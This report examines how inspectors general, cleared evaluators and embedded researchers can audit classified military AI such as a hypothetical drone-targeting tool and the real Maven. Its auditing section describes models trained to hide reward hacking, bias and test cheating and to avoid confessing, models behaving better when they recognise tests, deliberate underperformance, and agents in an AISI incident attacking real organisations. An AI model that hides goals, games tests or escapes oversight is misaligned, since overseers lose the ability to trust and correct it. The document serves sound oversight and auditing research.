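# Auditing Classified AI Systems: Inspectors General, Cleared Evaluators, Arms Control Inspection and Nuclear Surety

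## Classified AI and what an independent evaluation needs

A classified AI system is one whose purpose, data, model or test results a government keeps secret for national security reasons. Military and intelligence agencies have begun using AI to find possible targets in drone footage, analyse intelligence and run cyber operations. Much of this work is secret, so neither the public nor most of the people who know how such systems fail can check whether a system works or is used lawfully. A small number of insiders have to check on everyone else's behalf. In the United States, they include congressional committees, the Pentagon's test office and inspectors general, who work inside an agency, have statutory power to audit and investigate it, and must report to Congress. Outside specialists sometimes join them as cleared evaluators, people or bodies authorised to see classified information in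 order to test or review a system.

How much these people can find out depends partly on secrecy law and partly on the odd nature of software that learns from examples.

### Classification, clearances and need-to-know

*Classified National Security Information*, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the basic American rules for classification. It defines three levels by the harm an official expects from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must belong to a listed category, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems.

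Gannet is a hypothetical tool that searches drone video for vehicles carrying missile launchers, scores each vehicle, and passes those with high scores to an officer, who decides whether to recommend a strike. A contractor built it for the Air Force. Its error rates are Secret because an enemy who knew which vehicles Gannet misses would use those. Some of its training footage is Top Secret because it would reveal how sharp a particular sensor's images are.

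An engineer who wants to examine Gannet needs a clearance (an agency's finding that she is eligible for access), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and need-to-know. Need-to-know is an executive-branch decision that a person requires specific information for an authorised government task, and a well-qualified evaluator can still be refused on this ground. Even if she has a Top Secret clearance, the holder of the information, here the office that runs Gannet, must accept that she requires it. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast conversation between two lawyers who had both worked in government on national security, gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer who can see nuclear secrets for one case but nothing about a counter-terrorism operation elsewhere. Alan Rozenshtein recalled that when he worked in government, he had no idea what was happening two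 feet away.

The Secretary of Defense could go further and put Gannet in a special access program, a classified programme with stricter access limits than its classification level normally requires. The order allows this where the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal criteria for access are not enough, and the number of people with access must stay reasonably small. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system from within the National Archives, normally has access to such programmes, but an agency head can restrict that access to the office's director and one other employee. In extraordinarily sensitive cases, the agency head can restrict it to the director alone, who is unlikely to be able to examine a system like Gannet thoroughly without staff.

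Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. This is a good rule, but only people who already have authorised access can use the order's procedure for challenging a classification. If the Air Force hid Gannet's error rate to avoid embarrassment, an insider would have to challenge the decision.

### Four different secrets

A government can keep any one of Gannet's use, data, model and test secret while the others are open, so it helps to consider each separately.

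The use is what the tool does, where, and on whose orders, and it can be secret even when the software is an ordinary commercial product. The data includes the footage Gannet was trained on and the footage it now receives. Officials can classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals something the individual items do not, so a training set of public photographs might still be secret. The model is the trained software itself, and a military version may differ from the public one. The Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) after The Intercept sued for the records. The request doesn't prove what OpenAI delivered, but public tests of how often a model declines harmful instructions would reveal little about a version adjusted to decline less.

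A test can be secret even when the model it evaluates is sold to the public. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), set up classified testing of commercial models' cyber capabilities. Participating companies will presumably learn their own scores but the public will not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, and even a model's developers may not learn the scores if they lack clearances.

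An evaluator who sees only one of the four can go badly wrong. Suppose the Air Force tests Gannet on 200 images, half of them showing launchers and half showing other vehicles. Gannet misses 2 of the 100 launchers and wrongly flags 2 of the 100 other vehicles, so 98 of its 100 flags are right. An evaluator who read the test report without knowing how Gannet would be used would call it excellent. Now suppose that in the field it watches 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. At the same error rates, it finds 98 of the launchers but also flags 1,998 other vehicles, so fewer than one flag in twenty is right. The true rate of false flags is also uncertain. Because the test included only 100 other vehicles, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

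### Why nobody can read the rules

Gannet is a learned system, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Ashley Deeks, the law professor interviewed in the podcast, explained the process with a medical example in a talk for the University of Virginia School of Law. Programmers give an algorithm 1,000 labelled slides, 500 with lung cancer and 500 without. The algorithm extracts the features that distinguish the cancerous slides, even if a human cannot say what those features are. The programmers then test it on 200 new slides.

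The program receives a picture as a long list of numbers. It combines them with its weights, which are numbers set by training that determine what a model does, and repeats this through many layers until it produces a score. In symbols, score = f(x, w), where x is the picture, w is the weights and f is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights. The program scores a labelled picture, measures how far the score is from the right answer, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to more pictures. Engineers choose the data and decide what counts as an error, but they do not choose the final values of w.

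An auditor who reads an ordinary program can find the line that flags any vehicle with a launch tube and four axles, and can ask whether that rule is sensible. Gannet has no such line. Its code describes f, which might look much the same in a tool for finding tumours, and whatever Gannet has learned about launchers is spread across w, perhaps millions of unlabelled numbers. It may have learned to recognise launch tubes, or it may have learned that the launchers in its training footage stood under trees. Even if a researcher can say what one of the network's small computing units (its "neurons") responds to, the score comes from a great many of them acting together. Interpretability, the field that tries to work out why a network gave a particular output, can provide part of the explanation. How much it can provide depends on whether the auditor may examine the model's internals or only query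 it.

A learned system is also easy to change. Retraining on last month's footage produces new weights, which may fix errors in snow and introduce others in sand. Even with the same weights, results can get worse if the enemy repaints its trucks or the drones get a different camera, because the pictures no longer resemble the ones in the test. If Gannet runs on a language model, it also takes written instructions, known as a prompt, and an operator who adds "when in doubt, flag it" changes the tool without changing its weights. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of weights, inputs and instructions that was tested.

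### Commercial models on classified networks

Gannet no longer has to be a purpose-built model. In July 2025 the Pentagon selected Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with seven firms, which DW listed as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. Oracle became the eighth, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that all eight had approval for networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and at the semi-official Level 7, though some had yet to finalise their contracts.

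Anthropic was missing from the list, although its models were already running on classified systems. The company had insisted on contract terms against the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". It designated the company a supply chain risk and began to replace its models, and the two sides went to court. On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the replacement was about 90% complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Work on Maven, a military targeting platform, had moved months earlier. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Neither remark measures the models' error rates. Even a careful evaluation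 of a tool running on Anthropic's model at the start of the year would probably have described a tool that no longer existed by autumn.

Some of what outsiders know about the earlier contracts comes from records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

### The double black box

Deeks, who was deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council in 2021–22, has given the best-known account of what happens when secrecy and machine learning are combined. She sets it out in her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, and summarises it in a Just Security article of the same name. The outer box is national security secrecy, which keeps outsiders from knowing what the executive branch is doing and why. The inner box is the AI system, because even its makers don't fully understand how it turns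 inputs into outputs. Agencies are now using these systems in secret, and Deeks worries about what she calls public law values, which include whether officials act lawfully and competently, whether anyone can hold them responsible, and whether they have to give reasons.

Congress has the strongest formal powers, since it can legislate, investigate and withhold funding. But it depends on the executive for information, has few staff with the relevant expertise, and has long struggled to understand technically complex programmes even when it has access to them. It may not know which incidents to investigate, because nobody has told it that an AI tool was involved. Courts can act only when a case is brought, and they tend to defer to the executive. However, Deeks accepts that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on surveillance applications in secret, could ask about the basis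 for an AI-generated claim of probable cause.

Agency lawyers work closer to these systems but also have difficulty examining them. In *Losing public law values*, a book excerpt from the Miller Center, Deeks points out that a lawyer will find it hard to trace what data government scientists used for training, and harder still with a contractor's product. If the Air Force's lawyers cannot learn where Gannet's footage came from, they cannot say whether somebody collected part of it without a required warrant. Power shifts towards engineers, and lawyers become involved late, after the agency has bought the tool. Deeks recalls that even without AI, intelligence officials once misunderstood how a surveillance tool worked and described it incorrectly to the surveillance court.

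She counts inspectors general among those who will have a harder time but gives no reason specific to them. The most likely reason is that an inspector general can demand the records of a decision, but Gannet's records would show that a truck scored 91 and not why.

Deeks also expects "double unaccountability", in which classified AI makes it even harder to assign blame. After a drone strike kills civilians, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If the strike relied on a tool like Gannet, they must also work out how responsibility is divided among the contractor, the people who labelled the footage and the officer who trusted the score. Leaks, the informal remedy, also become less useful, because newspaper readers who could understand a leaked memo can do very little with a leaked algorithm.

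Deeks's main remedy, outlined in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), is a statute modelled on the law of covert action. That law requires the president to find personally that a secret operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives, and to report the finding to a few members of Congress, generally beforehand. The proposed statute would cover AI tools that could start a conflict or use force autonomously, tools that lead directly to detention or prosecution, and tools whose discovery could cause dangerous tension with other states. Before an agency used one, the president would sign an "AI Determination" describing the tool, naming the agencies allowed to use it, and concluding that its use is necessary, lawful and worth the risk. Congressional committees would get prompt notice and then updates, including on significant failures. Cabinet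 members could sign instead if the process proved too onerous for a president.

She would add a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and an interagency review of high-risk tools like the reviews earlier administrations set up for targeted killings. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that in March 2026 she still favoured presidential sign-off but expected only small steps from Congress unless there was a major crisis.

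It is unclear whether the statute would cover Gannet, and much would depend on the drafting. Gannet never fires anything, and an officer reviews its flags. But a wrong flag could kill people, and Deeks wants the law to cover tools that pose a significant risk to life.

### Objections

Rozenshtein, who admired the book, raised what is probably the deepest problem with its remedies, which is that they open the outer box of secrecy but not the inner box of the AI's own reasoning. Even after a president has signed off and a committee has questioned an official, that official may not know why the system picked a particular target. Deeks conceded that oversight would probably not reach the inner box directly. She thought it might do so indirectly, because officials who expect to be asked for reasons have an incentive to buy systems that produce some explanation, and Congress can withhold money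 until a tool's accuracy improves. Withholding money looks like the more reliable mechanism, because a competent tester can measure an error rate, whereas Deeks herself warned that a system's explanations may be made up.

Rozenshtein also objected that humans are black boxes too, and that a machine can be trained far more directly than a human targeter. Deeks replied that Congress can at least keep questioning a cabinet secretary until the answers start to make sense. She also cited an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers in three groups to encode a speed limit and apply it to the same driving data. The groups issued very different numbers of tickets because the law left open questions such as whether three seconds of speeding counts. The laws of war leave more questions open than a speed limit does. Rozenshtein's third point was that Washington is united on competition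 with China and will not slow anything down. Deeks largely agreed and put some hope in cautious allies.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, finds a mismatch in the statute. Covert-action and war-powers notices presume discrete, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports commanders may run around the clock. This leaves unclear whether Congress should hear about Gannet once, each time it flags a truck, or only after a mistake. Patel also doubts that members and their staffs could evaluate the material. She thinks technology companies, which Deeks lists as a possible check, are unlikely to restrain the agencies they are selling to. Her own suggestions lean towards publication, on the precedent of surveillance court opinions that the government was able to release in redacted form.

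Existing law may also get in the way. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examined six oversight bodies, in the United States, Britain, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could currently lawfully receive notice of an autonomous cyber weapon within 72 hours of its authorisation. The statutes that give these bodies access to secrets often also withhold particular ongoing operations from them. Malik and colleagues would also let overseers hold closed sessions to question the technical staff who reviewed the weapon, since consistent testimony is harder to fabricate than a written assurance. They know of no direct test of that idea in a classified setting.

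### Five questions for any evaluation

Deeks's proposals mostly specify who must approve a system and who must be told it exists. A committee could be fully notified about Gannet and still not know how often it is wrong. Someone has to examine the system to find that out. Five questions affect how much the examination is worth, whether an inspector general, a Senate investigator or a foreign weapons inspector carries it out.

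1. What may the evaluator see? Access to Gannet's test results does not bring access to its use, its data or its model, and the sum about false flags needed two of the four.
2. Does the evaluator have the skill? A clearance is a judgement about trustworthiness. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, a body of experts that Congress created, interviewed numerous officials who readily admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts.
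3. Who can stop or dismiss the evaluator? The Air Force could end a review of Gannet by firing the reviewer, but it could also do so quietly, by deciding that she no longer has a need-to-know.
4. Who must hear the findings or act on them? A damning report can sit in a safe if no law obliges anybody to read it or to answer it.
5. How long does a finding stay true after the system changes? If the contractor retrains Gannet every month, an evaluation that takes six months describes a version several generations old on the day it appears, unless someone has checked what the retraining changed.

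## What auditors can find in a model at each level of access

The public evidence on auditing learned systems comes from models that are not secret. Researchers have planted behaviours in language models and asked auditors to find them. In autumn 2026, two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. This work gives a rough idea of what an auditor could find out about a classified tool like Gannet, and how much her findings would depend on what the Air Force let her see.

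### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. She could put 10,000 pictures through Gannet and measure how often it misses a launcher or flags an ordinary truck. Those rates would hold for similar pictures but might not hold for others. If she suspected that Gannet had learned to look for trees instead of launchers, she could test it on pictures of launchers in a car park. But she would miss any fault that appears only on inputs she didn't try.

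White-box access adds the model's weights and its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes between input and output. The auditor could then search for a pattern of activity that appears whenever a picture contains foliage, suppress it, and see whether the score falls. If she finds the right pattern among the many in the model, this comes closer to an explanation than black-box testing does.

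The training data show what a model could have learned. If every launcher in Gannet's footage stood under trees, the auditor would know what to test next. She could also trace where the footage came from, which Deeks expects agency lawyers to find difficult. The footage wouldn't prove what Gannet had learned from it.

She can learn about the organisation around the model from documents and staff, but not from the weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that many risks depend as much on a developer's procedures and controls as on the model itself, and gives the example of whether a company's monitoring covers every place where its model runs. For Gannet, she would want to know who sets the score that triggers a flag, how often officers overrule flags, and whether the contractor left any bad results out of its test report.

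METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had this kind of access when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. METR read the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Such access lets a reviewer check whether a developer's public argument matches its private evidence. However, the developer supplies that evidence, so the method works badly if staff lie or don't know what their system does.

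### Finding behaviours that researchers planted

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the aim of reward hacking, which means getting high marks from the grader used in training without doing what the developers wanted. Then they trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest follow-up.

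The 2025 experiment also introduced a technique that later auditors have used. A chat model can write either side of a conversation, so the auditor has it produce the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

Four teams and one model are too few to compare methods, and a team that has heard the answer cannot repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore automated it. They made 56 versions of the openly available Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, and others gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, which might worry a defence ministry. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it.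 The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder method or a harsher one that penalised confessions directly.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now dated AI model from Anthropic. In each attempt, it questioned one version at length and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The auditor made 16 attempts on each version with each set of tools.

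The three most successful tools were all black-box. One asked the model for the user's next message. Another, prefilling, let the auditor write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continued. The third gave the model raw text to complete, with no conversation around it. These tools worked well only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers. Without the helper, success stayed at about 35%, the same as for ordinary conversation.

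| What the auditor had | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and raw text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Conversation and user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Conversation and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Conversation and results from a ready-made set of tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a white-box tool that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

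White-box tools helped little. On the versions that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the versions with the harsher training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

In one case a white-box tool did make a large difference. One version expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into recognisable topics. The topics included AI governance, so the auditor asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But raw text completion with a helper succeeded in 15 attempts without using the weights.

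The auditor often failed to use good evidence, which was part of the problem. Another version cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A human specialist or a newer model might have done better.

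When the auditor read summaries of the ready-made tests' results, it questioned the model about a third as often and spent many of those questions on suspicions from the summaries. It found models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the summaries, but it found models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60. An inspector general who starts from a contractor's test report could likewise ask fewer questions and spend many of them on the report's suspicions.

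How a version had learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as the tools. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the harsher training against confession. In that group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor won't know which group a real system resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow extra training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

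Every version in the benchmark had something hidden in it, so the success rates do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. An attempt could also count as successful even if most of its ten guesses were wrong. If an auditor brought the Air Force ten suspicions about Gannet, someone would still have to work out which one to believe.

Despite this benchmark's results, auditors may still need the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a 2025 auditing game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. A model that fails on purpose can give the same wrong answers as a weak one. In another 2025 study, Julian Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's internal activity before and after extra training. The agent inferred the subject of that training significantly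 more accurately than methods that relied on questioning the model. A similar comparison might be very useful for Gannet if the contractor retrains it every month, because an auditor with the weights from before and after retraining could concentrate on what had changed.

These detection rates also limit how much comfort an agency can take from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden behaviour, and its auditors would detect such a behaviour with probability d. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that remains after a clean audit is

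0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9].

With d at 58%, the best overall result in the benchmark, the chance falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With d at 22%, it falls only to about 8%.

### When a model recognises a test

That calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in an audit as it does in use. Some models can detect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves better when it does so will look safer than it is.

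Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, although some models often refused the tasks. This result is less reassuring the more often the models recognised the tests and behaved differently as a result.

Clean test results are weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of real uses, recognises a fraction r of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − r)p. If 300 test runs produce no failures, auditors can be 95% confident that this rate is below about 1%. If the model never recognises a test, that means p is also below about 1%. If it recognises nine tests in ten, p could be as high as about 10%. If it recognises every test,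 the clean runs put no limit on p.

Measuring r is hard. Testers can count how often a model says it is being tested, but the model may recognise a test without saying so. It may also recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway, in which case the results are still good evidence.

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute had given AI agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters, and according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an attack on a software supply chain. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer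 Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone therefore cannot show whether the newer models are safer or behaved well partly because they recognised the replay.

This is probably not a serious problem for a version of Gannet that only scores pictures. It matters more for systems built on the commercial language models that the Pentagon is now putting on its classified networks. An auditor can partly get around this problem by examining records of what a model did in real use, but she needs access to the organisation that runs the model to do so.

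### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators gained much more of this access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies approved what METR disclosed, and METR stated that the report noted every redaction they made that was important to its conclusions.

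In October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also held that evaluators should own no equity in the company they examine. The journalist Dmytro Syzov reports in *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (2026) that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, and compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

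Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Three weeks later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one Syzov describes. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that this had happened and list which important evidence it could and could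 not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside scientists might have been especially useful, but they couldn't see it.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. The company's pilot, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, gives four organisations narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research has the broadest task and will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on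 them or on their successors. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months there looking at training, testing and the company's internal use of its models.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish claims based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

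Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise. The rule on conversations may prove to be the most important restriction. An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitor has been off for a month. Apollo would then know what to look for, but readers may never learn of it if no record survives and the company won't confirm it.

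### What a secret facility would change

The Air Force could copy these arrangements for Gannet by giving a cleared team desks, accounts and permission to question the contractor's engineers. The team's report to an inspector general or a congressional committee could include secrets that a public report would have to leave out. In that one respect, a classified audit could be more complete than METR's published work.

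But the team would have fewer tools. The auditor in *AuditBench* was a commercial model, and its best results depended on a second model to write prompts. An auditor in a secret facility could use only software that security officials had approved for its network. *AuditBench* also used sparse autoencoders that Goodfire had already built for the public Llama model. Building one requires access to the model's internal activity, so nobody outside could build one for a secret model. The team would have to build its own, which would take computing power and time.

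Finding the people would be harder still. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, pointed out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests. Few people have worked on problems like these, and a member of Gannet's team would also need a clearance and need-to-know. Even without classification, confidentiality can limit what colleagues know about each other's work. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, under which only the researchers directly involved know about certain unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. This reduces leaks, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who might notice a mistake. If the Air Force could find only three qualified people and all three worked on the first audit, nobody would be left to give a fresh opinion.

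Outside researchers could not repeat the work either. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and auditing agent, so anyone who doubts the 58% can run the experiment again. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that publishing evidence and methods lets outsiders judge the evaluators too, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra admits that transparency has limits in practice. METR published the methods it used to investigate a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but not its prompts or code. Outsiders may not even learn that a classified audit took place. Secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that can prove which program they ran, might eventually let outsiders repeat some tests without seeing the weights.

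The Air Force could at least measure how good its cleared auditors are. Before they examined Gannet, a separate team could plant a known fault in each of several copies, mix in some unaltered ones, and count how many faults the auditors found and how many they reported that weren't there. The results would provide a value for d and the false-alarm rate that *AuditBench* doesn't measure. But the people who planted the faults could not then serve as auditors, so the exercise would take some of the Air Force's few specialists away from the audit.

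## The inspectors general's evaluation of Maven

The Inspector General Act of 1978 and similar laws already give inspectors general much of the legal authority they would need to audit Gannet. They can recommend changes but cannot order them.

In February 2026 the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, finished a joint evaluation of Maven. Maven, the closest real counterpart to Gannet, finds, labels and tracks objects and people in images and video from aircraft and satellites. The evaluation took 17 months, and the whole report is secret.

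### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation begins with a memorandum to the officials whose work the evaluators will examine. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (June 2026) is a short example. OIG stands for office of inspector general, and DoW for Department of War, a secondary name for the Defense Department that its inspector general adopted after an executive order of September 2025. In the memorandum, the evaluators set out their objective, list the offices they will visit and ask for two contacts within five days. One must be a fairly senior employee who knows the subject, and the other a general, admiral or senior executive who can deal with the inspector general's leadership if necessary.

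In the same memorandum, the evaluators demand access to whatever people and materials they determine to be necessary, citing the Inspector General Act as their authority. Normally the holder of a secret decides who needs to know it, but here the evaluators decide. They are more flexible about the evaluation's objective, which they may revise, and they invite management's suggestions on it.

DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024) is the same inspector general's evaluation of the office that leads the Pentagon's AI strategy and policy. The fieldwork consisted entirely of reading directives and unfinished drafts and interviewing officials from four organisations. The evaluators then sent out a draft report for comment. The AI office asked them to attribute the Pentagon's uneven use of AI to its "siloed structure" rather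 than to a missing plan. They refused because they had no evidence for that explanation, but they accepted a correction about which earlier strategies the current one had replaced.

The inspector general tracks the recommendations in the final report. "Resolved" means only that management has agreed to a recommendation or proposed a suitable remedy, while "closed" means that the evaluators have verified the remedy. They closed one recommendation when officials produced the missing plan, and left another open until the Pentagon published two basic documents on AI policy, one of which had been due by 1 June 2022. The follow-up of June 2026 covers open recommendations from this report, so the Pentagon had apparently still not satisfied the evaluators four years after the deadline.

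### The right of access and the power to stop a review

The law is most explicit about access for the inspector general of the Intelligence Community, who oversees programmes under the Director of National Intelligence. The Director is responsible for integrating the work of the 18 intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives this inspector general direct access to all records about those programmes, and to any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors. A high classification or a special compartment alone does not justify a refusal. Employees and contractors who fail to cooperate can lose their jobs or contracts.

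This inspector general can also subpoena data "in any medium" from outside the government, which on a plain reading could include a model's weights. The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena witnesses who are not federal employees, so it could require a contractor's engineer to explain how the company trained Gannet.

Three officials can stop a review. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* gives the Defense Secretary this power, and a separate section on the CIA's inspector general gives it to the CIA Director.

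| Who can stop a review | Which reviews | Grounds | What Congress hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | Those needing information on sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, some criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security | Necessary to preserve national security interests | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the Secretary's reasons within another 30 |
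| Director of National Intelligence | Any by the Intelligence Community's inspector general | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | The Director's reasons within 7 days |
| CIA Director | Any by the CIA's inspector general | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | The Director's reasons within 7 days |

A review of Maven needs information about intelligence, so the Secretary of Defense could have vetoed it. The Pentagon's inspector general works under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" on such subjects, even when the Secretary doesn't use the veto. Congress would learn of a veto but might wait 60 days for the reasons. The inspectors general for the CIA and the Intelligence Community can send the intelligence committees their own comments on a veto. These provisions don't let a committee overturn a veto, so it would have to use other powers,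 such as withholding money.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not try to interfere with its inspector general's work, refuse records or restrict the office's budget, according to NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) and its 2025 counterpart. Each report covers six months in which the office issued a review of the agency's AI. But such statements cannot account for reviews that an office never opened because it expected a refusal.

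### Dismissals

Only the President can remove the inspectors general of the CIA and the Intelligence Community, and he must give the intelligence committees detailed, case-specific reasons at least 30 days beforehand. Similar notice rules apply to the inspectors general of the large departments. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the required notice, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the dismissals broke the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the President could give notice and dismiss them again.

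Storch led the NSA inspector general's office when it joined a review of that agency's AI in 2021, and he led the Pentagon inspector general's office when it opened the Maven evaluation. He was dismissed four and a half months into that evaluation. The staff finished it, and there is no public evidence of whether his departure slowed it or changed its conclusions.

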